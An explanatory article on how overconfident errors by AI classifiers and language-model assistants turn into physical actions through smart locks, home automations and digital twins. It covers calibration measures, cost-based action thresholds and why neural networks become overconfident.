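# Confident wrong decisions by AI systems that become physical actions in connected devices

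## How a model's output becomes a physical action

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now help run locks, lights, heaters and alarms. A camera above a front door sends a picture to a model, the model returns an answer such as "resident at the door", and other software turns that answer into a command for the lock. If the answer is wrong, the lock still carries out the command unless something blocks it first. The model's uncertainty is an obvious reason to block a command, but in many homes the lock never receives that information.

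A connected device is a household or industrial device that software can read or operate over a network, such as a smart lock, networked thermostat, doorbell camera or factory pump. An actuator is the part of a device that changes the physical world, such as the motor that slides a lock's bolt, the siren of an alarm or the valve on a radiator. A doorbell camera has no significant actuator, but its pictures can trigger the actuators of other devices.

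A model's accuracy and confidence are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, regardless of how confident it was in them. Confidence is the probability it gives, in numbers or words, that a particular answer is right. Suppose a face-recognition model labels 1,000 visitors to a front door and gets 980 right. Its accuracy is 98%, but that figure doesn't show whether its label for any one visitor is right. The model's confidence in that label is evidence about whether it is right, provided the confidence is reliable.

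A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence is high enough for the system to act on it. Suppose an owner sets a lock to open when the model is at least 95% confident that the person at the door is a resident. A stranger arrives, the model returns "resident, 97%", and the door opens. At 60%, the answer would be just as wrong, but the door would stay shut. It would also stay shut at 97% if the owner had set the threshold to 99%, so whether a wrong answer counts as a confident error depends on the system's settings as well as the model's output.

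### From the camera to the bolt

Engineers use the name cyber-physical system for machinery in which computers sense and steer a physical process. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, drew on 186 studies of such systems and divide them into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. One decision at a front door passes through all five, and then the lock reports back:

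1. The sensor, here the camera, captures an image. Rain, glare and darkness spoil the evidence at this point, before any model has run.
2. The model turns the image into an answer. Many models give a probability to every answer on a list: resident 0.97, stranger 0.02, nobody 0.01.
3. A decision rule, which is ordinary software, sets the answer against a condition that somebody wrote earlier, such as "if a resident is at the door after 4 p.m., unlock".
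4. The software sends a command to the lock, over the home network or by way of the manufacturer's servers. The command names a device and an action and usually little else.
5. The actuator draws the bolt.
6. The lock reports back, and the app on the owner's phone changes from "locked" to "unlocked".

The word in the app is the device's reported state, which can differ from what the device is doing. Even a correct report can leave out detail. European-style mortise locks have both a bolt and a latch, and some smart models move the two independently. Google Home, Google's platform for household devices, had used a single word to describe both mechanisms. According to Kerns (2026), in *Google Home now works better with a wider range of smart locks*, the platform gained control over each of them in August 2026 and now reports the lock's state more fully.

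Khan and colleagues describe how uncertainty carries over from one stage to the next. A poor estimate of the present state leads to poor predictions, then to poor decisions, and finally to a poor movement of the machine. They also describe how a well-built system limits this by repeatedly correcting itself, using the example of a small drone that has to hover at 10 metres. Its barometer gives noisy readings and gusts push it about, so the controller keeps comparing the estimated height with the desired height and adjusting the throttle. One bad reading usually does little damage because another follows at once.

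The lock on the front door also gives feedback, but its report confirms only that the bolt moved, not that the person who just walked in lives there.

### Three routes to a command

Home systems differ most at the decision rule, and the differences settle how much of the model's confidence survives.

The most cautious arrangement is a classifier with an action threshold. A classifier is a model that chooses among fixed labels and gives each a probability. The action threshold is the confidence at or above which the system acts without asking anyone, and how high to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With a threshold of 95%, a smart lock opens if the model labels a visitor "resident" with 97% confidence and stays shut if the confidence is 60%. At 60% the system abstains, which means it waits, sends the owner a question or passes the case on instead of acting on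 its answer. The threshold only stops low-confidence answers, so a stranger whom the model labels "resident" with 97% confidence still gets in.

Most household automations start when the system recognises an event. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* describes three parts. A starter, such as "a person is seen" or "there is a leak", triggers the automation. Optional conditions restrict it, for instance to certain hours or to times when everyone is away. The automation then carries out its actions, such as switching on a lamp. If an automation has several starters, any one of them can trigger it.

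No condition on Google's list concerns the model's confidence. The camera software may well apply its own threshold before it issues the label "person", but the list gives the owner no way to set one, and the automation receives only the label. For example, the model might assign 97% confidence to "person" when a visitor stands under the porch light, and 55% when a coat hangs on the railing in fog. If both figures exceed any threshold the camera software applies, the automation receives the same label and takes the same action in both cases.

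Google warns that the detection of faces, people, packages and animals "may not always be reliable", and it gives lighting, camera position and weather as reasons. The owner sees this warning once, on a help page, but the automation receives no warning when fog makes a detection less reliable. Conditions such as "only after 10 p.m." usefully reduce the opportunities for a mistake, but they test other facts about the house and do not check whether the model's detection is correct.

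A third route is through a language-model assistant, which uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to interpret requests or camera images and to operate devices. When the owner says "lock up, I'm going to bed", the model receives those words together with a list of devices and permitted commands. It then writes a tool call, which is a structured command, such as "lock front door", that the model sends to other software to run.

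Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI programs to outside tools. Home Assistant, a home-automation system that people can run on their own hardware, supports it. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an app such as Claude or ChatGPT can control the house through whichever sets of tools the user allows. The broadest set permits any action, and only administrators can use it. These permissions limit what the model can control but set no minimum level of confidence for its actions.

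An ordinary tool call has fields for the device and the action but not for a probability. For example, a model may assign almost equal probability to "porch light" and "porch heater" when it interprets a mumbled request. If it then outputs "porch heater, on", the command is identical to one that followed from a clear request, so the heater turns on in either case.

Systems can be designed to take uncertainty into account. Drones and robots commonly use the Kalman filter, a method for combining noisy measurements, and Khan and colleagues point out that it uses probability as a weight to decide which information to trust. A less certain measurement counts for less in the final estimate. The label "person" can't be weighted this way if it arrives without a confidence figure. A designer could add a confidence figure to every label and tool call, and a rule for using it at the receiving end, but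 the figure would have to be reliable.

Google has added a limited form of abstention to Gemini, the AI model that runs its home assistant. Keverenge (2026) reported in November, in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, that Gemini can now reply with a question when several devices match a request, where it might previously have guessed. This should catch a request that matches both the porch light and the porch heater. But if Gemini misreads a request and finds only one device that fits the misreading, it presumably carries out the command without asking.

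### Google's camera automations of May 2026

On 27 May 2026, Google (2026) began letting consumers in the Gemini for Home early-access programme start automations from their own descriptions of events in camera footage, as Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026) confirmed. The user types a description of an event, chooses which cameras should look for it, and selects what the other devices in the home should do when Gemini finds a match. Cameras could already start automations for fixed categories. Google's list of starters dates the ones for people, packages, vehicles and familiar faces to December 2024. Gemini for Home, the assistant that has replaced Google Assistant on the company's speakers, displays, doorbells and cameras, could also already identify events in camera footage. It entered early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's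 *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*.

Google suggested starting with events such as a parcel arriving from Amazon, children coming to the door, a raccoon by the bins, a car with its door still open, somebody putting the rubbish out, and "Red BMW enters driveway". One example, a man called Luke stepping out of a car, needs Familiar Faces, the feature that matches faces to names.

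Its advice is that users describe only things the camera can clearly see. To refer to people, they should write "person", "people" or "someone", or turn on Familiar Faces and use a name.

Engineers can test a fixed category such as "vehicle" on a large stock of pictures and count the mistakes before anyone buys the camera, but they cannot test every sentence a customer might type. "Red BMW enters driveway" is right only if the colour, the make and the direction of travel are all right, yet the automation receives only a yes or no. Google promised in its announcement that "anything your camera can see can now become the trigger", but anything the camera model wrongly reports can also trigger an automation.

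Google's instructions for the feature are much more modest than its announcement. Camera events may take a minute or so to start an automation, and Google tells users not to rely on them for anything time-sensitive or for "any safety and security purposes". The feature requires the Advanced tier of a Google Home Premium subscription and works in US English. In its guidance on scripted automations, Google says automations in general are for convenience only and asks users not to build any that could cause injury or harm by failing to start or stop.

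Google's list of actions for automations gives locks partial protection. It includes locking a smart lock, unless the lock requires a PIN code, but not unlocking one. This makes sense because unlocking a door by mistake leaves the house open, while locking it by mistake is usually just a nuisance. An automation may still be able to unlock a door, because the list also includes free-form "Hey Google" commands, whose effects depend on the assistant and the lock. The list is also in some tension with Google's advice against using camera events for security. It includes arming a security system, so an owner can use Google's own features to arm the alarm when a camera detects the family car leaving the driveway.

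On 16 September 2026, Google widened the tool-call route by opening early access to Home MCP, which lets outside AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) read and control a Google Home. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can access every device and its event history, but that Google still blocks agents from unlocking doors. Google warns in its developer documentation that a connection can produce "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". For now, early access is limited to US subscribers to the Advanced plan, who must each create a Google Cloud project and credentials before they can use it.

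Keverenge reports that by November these agents could also create and update household automations, which links a tool call to an event automation. A language model writes the rule once. After that, a camera label triggers it, perhaps every day, and neither a language model nor a person checks the case again. If the agent misunderstood what the owner wanted, the rule repeats the mistake each time it runs.

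In November, Google Home camera descriptions also began to include sounds such as breaking glass, footsteps, sirens and a barking dog, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*. Google had already let its indoor cameras use pets' names in June, so a description can read "Fido is walking in the kitchen" instead of "A dog is walking in the kitchen". Google expects this to reduce misidentifications, and it may, but the description with the name is a more specific claim and is worded no more tentatively.

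### Digital twins that display and twins that command

Offices, factories and hospitals can do the same things on a larger scale with a digital twin, a software model that uses live data to track a physical thing or place. Operators sometimes also use the twin to control what it tracks. In an office building, the twin combines sensor data on temperatures, door positions and signs of occupancy into a picture of every floor.

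Some digital twins only display data from the building and can't control its equipment. If a model inside the twin wrongly infers that a meeting room is empty, the room's square on the floor plan turns grey. An operator may spot the mistake, or check by phoning the room or walking upstairs. The operator may also trust the screen and switch off the ventilation, so the error can still cause harm, but it has no physical effect unless a person acts on it.

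Other twins also send commands, so data flow in both directions. If such a twin infers that the room is empty, it can close the air supply and lock the door directly. It then records the room as empty, closed and locked, and bases its next decision on that record. As in the home, the model's uncertainty can affect the action only if the system keeps it. If the twin stores "empty, 60%" instead of just "empty", a rule can require more than 60% confidence before changing the ventilation.

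Digital twins can also help reduce errors. Khan and colleagues list them, together with simulation, among the methods engineers use to manage uncertainty. For example, engineers can test a command on the software copy before sending it to the building. The test is only as reliable as the copy is accurate. If the copy wrongly lists the meeting room as empty, a trial run of locking it will show no problem.

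An owner can take a system that only displays a model's output and make it control equipment, without improving the model. For example, a guess that used to colour a square on the floor plan now shuts a damper in the ceiling.

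## How a confident error differs from an inaccurate model

A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how often the lock or damper it controls will do the wrong thing. The model's confidence when it is wrong also matters. Suppose a model is wrong about one visitor in ten, but always with low confidence. A lock with a high action threshold won't let anyone in by mistake. If another model is wrong about only one visitor in fifty, but with 97% confidence each time, the same lock can let strangers into a busy office every day.

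An engineer therefore also needs to know how well the model's confidence matches its results, especially at the confidence level where the device acts.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its results: of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, write the condition as

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

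for almost every level of confidence c. They stress that this describes groups of answers and tells nobody whether a particular answer is right. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 10 will be wrong, and a lock with a threshold of 99% will act on all 10. The owner accepted that rate by choosing the threshold. An overconfident model, whose confidence is higher than the share of its answers that prove right, exceeds the rate without any sign of it in the figures the lock receives.

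Calibration is useful because people disagree about how bad each mistake is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibrated probabilities let people use the same prediction but weigh the possible errors in their own way. One owner can require 99% confidence at the front door and 70% at the garden shed, using the same model for both.

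The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of them that are right and cₖ their average confidence. An invented door model with 1,000 answers shows the arithmetic:

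| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

A lock that acts only at 0.99 confidence uses only the answers in the bottom row, where 5% are wrong rather than the expected 1%, even though the ECE is a seemingly small 0.038.

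The Brier score measures something broader. For each answer, the tester takes the probability the model gave to every option, subtracts 1 if that option was true and 0 if it wasn't, squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the average over all answers:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

The version of the Brier score used here runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. If a camera model gives probabilities of 0.97 for resident, 0.02 for stranger and 0.01 for nobody, it scores 0.0014 when a resident is at the door and 1.90 when a stranger is. A more hesitant wrong answer, with 0.60 for resident and 0.39 for stranger, scores 0.73. Accuracy counts both wrong answers the same, but the Brier score is much worse for the confident one. The Brier score also combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a poor score doesn't show which of the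 two is at fault.

### Accuracy and calibration vary separately

Brom and Weigang tested several versions of Laya, an open model that returns a probability for each option in a list supplied as text. Each version had to choose which of five intentions lay behind a request to a voice assistant. On 1,000 requests in Portuguese, three versions that the researchers had not trained for the task were almost equally accurate, at 73.1%, 73.6% and 73.9%, but their confidence matched their accuracy to different degrees, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.110, 0.051 and 0.158. The first version was overconfident, the second slightly so, and the third underconfident, meaning that its answers were right more often than its confidence implied.

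Accuracy can also change while calibration stays almost the same. One of these versions was 73.6% accurate in Portuguese and 88.7% accurate in English, with ECEs of 0.051 and 0.059. In the extreme case, a model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If 900 of every 1,000 visitors are residents, a model that ignores faces and answers "resident, 90%" for everybody has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.18, compared with 0 for a model that recognised everyone with full confidence.

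Engineers can also change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's internal scores by a single number, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change which option ranks first. *Early Detection of Water Stress by Plant Electrophysiology* (2026) applied it to a classifier that reads electrical signals from plants to guide irrigation. The correction reduced the share of answers in the highest confidence group from 37% to 30% and left accuracy unchanged.

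*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) reports a larger improvement in a system that diagnoses faults in networked devices and repairs them automatically. Calibration cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 to 0.003 and its Brier score from 0.091 to 0.069. Before calibration, the system's confidence scores were most inflated at the high end, where it made most of its automatic repair decisions. A gap that looked minor on the chart therefore meant that the system underestimated its chance of making the wrong repair.

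### How confident a lock needs to be

The right threshold for acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm from wrongly opening the door to a stranger, R the harm from wrongly refusing a resident, and p the probability that the visitor is a resident.

- If the lock opens, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it stays shut, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × R.

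Opening is at least as good as staying shut when (1 − p) × F ≤ p × R. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

open when p ≥ F / (F + R)

Suppose an owner thinks that letting in one stranger is as bad as leaving residents outside 99 times. Then F = 99, R = 1 and the threshold is 0.99. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for any choice between acting and holding back. The rule can also produce a very low threshold. If missing a leak is ten times as bad as shutting off the water unnecessarily, a valve should close once the probability of a leak reaches 1/11, or about 9%.

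A lock that prompts its owner when the model's confidence is low needs a slightly different formula, because the prompt interrupts the owner whether or not the model was right. Brom and Weigang give the threshold as 1 minus the ratio of the burden of a review to the harm of a wrong action. If a wrong opening is as bad as 100 interruptions, the threshold is again 0.99.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a threshold how bad a wrong action is assumed to be relative to a wrong refusal. *Trail* (2026) describes a smart-home controller that refuses a command when its confidence falls below 0.27, a figure its developers chose using test requests. If that confidence is a calibrated probability, 0.27 is the right threshold when a wrong action is only about 0.37 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That threshold seems fair for a lamp, which the user can switch off again, but it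 would be far too low for a front door.

### Two locks with the same accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people come to a door, 900 of them residents and 100 strangers, with F = 99 and R = 1. Two models each mistake 50 of the strangers for residents and make no other errors, so both are 95% accurate. Both also give a confidence of 0.99 or more to 800 of the residents. They differ only in how confident they are when they are wrong. Model A gives less than 0.99 to all 50 strangers it mislabels, while model B gives 0.99 or more to 20 of them.

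| Arrangement | Residents let in | Strangers let in | Residents refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, threshold 0.99 | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B, threshold 0.99 | 800 | 20 | 100 | 2,080 |
| Either model, no threshold | 900 | 50 | 0 | 4,950 |
| Door that never opens by itself | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

With the threshold in place, model A's only loss comes from the 100 residents who have to use their keys. Model B has the same loss plus 20 × 99 = 1,980 for the strangers, so its total is almost 21 times that of model A, even though the two are equally accurate. Its total is also more than twice that of an ordinary lock with no model. Nine confident errors among the 1,000 visitors would be enough to make the automatic lock worse than a key.

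Without the threshold, the lock opens for everyone labelled "resident", and the two models become equally harmful. Model A is still less confident in its mistakes, but the lock doesn't use that information. An automation that receives only the label "person" or "familiar face", as in the Google Home rules described earlier, can't use it either. Better accuracy can help such an automation, but the quality of the confidence figures makes no difference to it. *General Decision Models* (2026) makes the broader point that distorted probabilities don't affect a software decision that needs only the top answer, but do distort one that compares them with a threshold.

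Language models can similarly fail to act on their own confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip difficult questions. A right answer earned one point, skipping earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a stated penalty. Raising the penalty as high as 100 points barely changed how often the models skipped. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored below zero, so each would have done better by skipping every question.

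The researchers then applied the threshold formula to each model's reported confidence instead of letting the model decide. Every score improved. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no score reached zero, most likely because the reported confidence was much too high. The models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, but the experiment still separates inflated confidence from a failure to act on whatever confidence a system has, two faults that a single score would combine.

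Yamin and colleagues found the second fault in more recent small models that might run on home hardware. Given the costs of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, these models estimated a probability and then chose whether to act. They often chose an action that contradicted the probability they had just given, and their probabilities shifted when only the costs changed. Training on worked decisions made them much more consistent. For a lock, it is simpler to have ordinary software weigh the probability against the costs.

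### When 0.99 doesn't mean 0.99

The threshold formula uses the true probability that the visitor is a resident, but the lock has only the model's confidence. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, worked out how to set the threshold when the two may differ. They assume that the user knows only the costs and an upper limit on the model's calibration error. For each possible threshold, they find the most the user could lose, compared with the best threshold in hindsight, across all models and populations within that limit. They then pick the threshold for which this maximum loss is smallest.

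For thresholds in the middle of the range, the answer is to change nothing. If the costs imply a threshold of 0.9, it stays there as long as the ECE is below 0.1. Near the ends, it moves outwards. If the ECE may be as large as α and the ordinary threshold F/(F + R) is above 1 − α, the new threshold is

α × F / R, or 1 if that is smaller

With F = 99 and R = 1, an ECE of 0.01 leaves the threshold at 0.99, but an ECE of about 0.0101 raises it to 1, and the door never opens. The change is abrupt because ECE is an average, so a model with a small ECE may have all of its error in the answers the lock acts on. If the user has a limit on the largest gap in any confidence group, the threshold rises more gradually. A maximum gap of 0.015 raises it from 0.99 to 0.995, and a maximum gap of 0.02 raises it to 1.

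Few models meet such a strict limit. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, had the highest accuracy in Brom and Weigang's English test, at 96.2%, and its ECE was 0.019. A lock owner who knew only that ECE and followed Rothblum and Yona's rule would keep the door shut. When the threshold for acting is low, the rule makes devices act more readily. If the leak detector's ECE might be 0.1, the valve with the 9% threshold should close on practically any prediction.

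Rothblum and Yona tested their rule on records of 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen. For that group, decisions based on the model's predictions were sometimes worse than decisions made without it. The more cautious threshold effectively removed this harm. But when the researchers assumed a large calibration error despite having plenty of training data, they lost much of the model's benefit.

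The two locks show both results. The example so far has left some confidence figures open, so suppose the models' answers are as follows:

- Model A gives exactly 0.99 to its 800 confident answers and 0.90 to the other 150 people it labels "resident", of whom 100 are residents.
- Model B gives exactly 0.99 to its 820 confident answers and 0.77 to the other 130 people it labels "resident", of whom 100 are residents.
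- Both give 1.00 to the 50 strangers they recognise.

Model A's ECE is then 0.043 and model B's is 0.012. Both exceed 0.0101, so the rule shuts both doors, at a cost of 900 each. That is a good decision for model B, which would have cost 2,080 to use, but it wastes 800 for model A, which would have cost only 100. Model A is the better lock even though its ECE is more than three times model B's.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a rain forecast to explain how ECE can mislead in this way. On half of the days, the forecast is 40% and it rains 20% of the time. On the other half, the forecast is 60% and it rains 80% of the time. Every forecast is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who thinks getting wet is as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly will take one when the chance of rain is at least 50%. Correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would change none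 of this person's decisions, because each forecast stays on the same side of 50%, so their loss from miscalibration is zero.

Another user could lose from the same forecasts. Someone with a threshold of 70% leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 60%, although the true chance of rain is 80%. Hu and Wu therefore define the calibration decision loss as the most that any user could gain from having the predictions corrected, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.2 allows a loss of 0.04 to 0.4 for the worst-affected user. The loss grows in proportion to the stakes, so a small calibration error at a lock with F = 99 can still cause a large loss.

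Correcting Model A's figures would change its 0.99 to 1.00 and its 0.90 to 0.67, but as with the first umbrella carrier, the decision would stay the same. Model A's large calibration error lies entirely in answers that the lock already rejects or rightly accepts. Model B's 0.99 would become 0.976, because 800 of those 820 people are residents. That is below the lock's threshold, so the lock would stay shut and save 1,180.

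### Errors above the threshold

An owner who has already chosen a threshold can measure the cost directly. Per visitor, it is

F × (share of visitors wrongly let in) + R × (share wrongly refused)

which gives 0.10 for model A and 2.08 for model B. The most informative single figure is the error rate among the cases above the threshold. Model A's is 0 out of 800. Model B's is 20 out of 820, or 2.4%. Opening for a whole group of visitors is worthwhile only if the error rate in the group is no higher than R/(F + R), which is 1% with these costs, so model B fails. Neither overall accuracy nor ECE reveals this.

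*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) instead uses a high-confidence error rate, which is the share of all cases in which an assistant is wrong and rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 or more. On the legal questions tested, the rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. For model B it would be 2.0%, or 20 in 1,000. This rate shows how many confident errors to expect in total, but it can be low just because a model is seldom confident, so the owner also needs to know how many residents are left outside.

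*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a measure for decisions that depend on a confidence threshold. It finds the range of confidence where the model's total error is largest. This protects people who haven't yet chosen a threshold, since any range might matter to them. The measure would still rank model A below model B, because it includes errors around 0.90 even though this lock never opens at that confidence.

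The error rate above a confidence threshold can be much lower than the overall rate. In Portuguese, Jev got 53 of Brom and Weigang's 1,000 requests wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. Among the 819 answers with confidence of at least 0.97, it made 6 errors, or 0.7%. Even at a reported probability of 1.00, 4 of 728 answers were wrong, though Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean 0.995. If those requests had been visitors to the example door, an error rate of 0.7% would have been low enough.

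Brom and Weigang also calculated the average penalty per request for the overconfident version of Laya, counting each referral to a person as 1. When a wrong action counted as 10, the average was 0.99, practically the same as having a person check everything. When a wrong action counted as 100, it was 3.04, about three times as high. Temperature scaling lowered the first average to 0.79, which made the model worth using, and the second to 1.28, which was still worse than having a person check everything.

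An error rate measured above a confidence threshold may not hold for every kind of case. *MMDM* (2026) examined Jev's answers with confidence of at least 0.9 on different tasks. Average confidence was 0.969 on choosing a search strategy and 0.968 on recognising emotions from context, but accuracy was 97.6% on the first task and 50.0% on the second. A home assistant that uses the same threshold for "who is at the door?" and "does this person look distressed?" could likewise be much less accurate on the second question.

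The number of cases checked also matters, because a good model makes few confident errors. Brom and Weigang calculate that an owner who wants to be 95% sure that at least 99% of accepted answers are right needs 298 accepted cases without a mistake. At ten openings a day, that means checking every opening for about a month. A threshold can also fail when the cases change. In *Zuse* (2026), a threshold set to keep errors within 5% on one set of test questions allowed 8.9% on another.

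Calibration, which corrects a model's confidence figures, won't always fix a model that fails this test. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that calibration can't, on its own, fix a model that ranks its answers badly. Model B, for example, gives the same 0.99 to 800 residents and 20 strangers. Calibration can lower that figure to 0.976 for all of them, but no threshold can then let in the residents and keep out the strangers. Model B needs better evidence or a better way of telling its good answers from its bad ones.

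### The opposite fault

An underconfident model keeps a device from acting when it should. Suppose a third model recognises all 1,000 visitors correctly but never reports a confidence above 0.95. If the lock's threshold is 0.99, it never opens, and the 900 residents have to use their keys. Unlike model B's fault, this one is easy to fix by recalibration, because the model already separates residents from strangers.

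*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from underconfidence when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Jev set the priority of customer complaints, and rating a complaint too low carried twice the penalty of rating it too high. When software took Jev's top answer, the penalties totaled 1,080 per 10,000 complaints. When it used Jev's probabilities to choose the rating with the lowest expected penalty, the total rose to 2,300. Jev had given too much probability to the next rating up, so the software raised many ratings that had been right.

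In another test, a missed phishing email carried the same penalty as 20 false alarms. Under the threshold formula, the software then flags any email whose probability of being phishing is at least 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all of the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the software flagged 498 of the 500 emails, although about half were legitimate. In the complaints test, using the probabilities often reduced the penalties for weaker models, because their top answers were poor. Engineers therefore can't assume that a threshold improves a system, and have to compare the penalties it produces with those from using the top answer alone.

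Whether overconfidence or underconfidence is worse depends on the device. At the example door, underconfidence can cost at most 900, if every resident is refused, while overconfidence could cost 9,900 if every stranger got in. For the leaking pipe, underconfidence is worse, because a detector that gives real leaks too low a probability leaves the valve open, and a missed leak costs more than closing the valve unnecessarily. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) describes the same pattern in weather forecasts, where a bias towards missing frost costs a grower more than a bias towards protecting the crop unnecessarily. A single model can have both faults. In *MMDM*'s tests, Jev's confidence was 38.6 percentage points above its accuracy on recognising emotions and 29.0 points below it on workflow decisions.

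## Why models are confident when they are wrong

Most classifiers calculate confidence by comparing the labels on their list with one another, whether the input is a camera image, a sound recording, a radio signal or a motion reading. This calculation doesn't check whether any of the labels describes the input well, which is one reason a wrong label can come with 97% confidence.

### From scores to probabilities

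Most of these classifiers are neural networks, models that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The last layer gives each label a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which makes every result positive. It then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

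pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for label k and pₖ is its probability. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, follow the usual practice of taking the highest probability as the model's confidence. For a door camera, the arithmetic might look like this:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.97 | 0.9994 |
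| Stranger | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Nobody | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so if all three scores fell by 10, the probabilities would stay the same. Very low scores for every label might be a sign that the picture shows something unfamiliar, but softmax removes that information.

A model's confidence rises as the gap between its top score and the others widens. Doubling every score leaves "resident" on top but raises the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.9994. A lock with a threshold of 0.99 would open only after the doubling.

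### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each training example, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the picture in the table shows a resident, the loss is about 0.03 with the original scores and 0.0006 with the doubled ones. Even when the label is already right, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between scores, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1.

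The gaps between scores also widen on pictures outside the training set, including those the model gets wrong. If the picture shows a stranger, doubling the scores raises the loss from 3.8 to 7.6. Training doesn't correct this, because by that stage the model may label nearly all of its training pictures correctly and have few mistakes left to learn from. Its confidence on new pictures can keep rising after its accuracy has levelled off.

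*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to the problem by comparing a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate but clearly overconfident. Late in training, a large network's error rate on test pictures kept falling slightly while its loss rose, because its probabilities were getting worse. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, tended to worsen with greater depth, greater width and weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small.

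The overconfidence was easy to correct on similar pictures. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a result in which temperature scaling cut a 110-layer network's expected calibration error from 12.67% to 0.96%.

Later work weakened the idea that bigger and more accurate networks must be more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated. Size and the amount of training data didn't fully explain the differences between models, and the design of the network also mattered. Obadinma and colleagues' ResNet, a common type of image network, was slightly overconfident on the CIFAR-100 image collection (88.1% accuracy, 91.6% average confidence) but slightly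 underconfident on Caltech-101 (96.6% accuracy, 93.6% average confidence).

These comparisons use test pictures that resemble the training pictures. A home changes after a device is installed, so good calibration on the original kind of data may not last. Ovadia and colleagues had shown by 2019 that temperature scaling works less well once the inputs change, as Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues note in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*.

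### Inputs that fit none of the labels

A softmax classifier must divide all its probability among the labels it has. If a doorbell model's only labels are "person", "dog" and "cat", it has to classify a raccoon as one of them. A microphone model with labels for breaking glass, sirens, barking and footsteps has the same problem when somebody drops a tray of cutlery. The sound may resemble breaking glass only slightly, but if it resembles the other three even less, "breaking glass" can get nearly all the probability. Adding a label for "something else" helps, but only as far as the training examples cover the many things it could mean.

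Requiring a model to be highly confident before it triggers an action doesn't always prevent wrong actions. *TaFall* (2026) describes a fall detector that reads heat images and raises an alarm only if the probability of a fall exceeds 95%. It raised a false alarm when a person left the camera's view and the model labelled the warm part of a bed as a human body. Such cases were rare, and the overall false alarm rate was 0.00126%.

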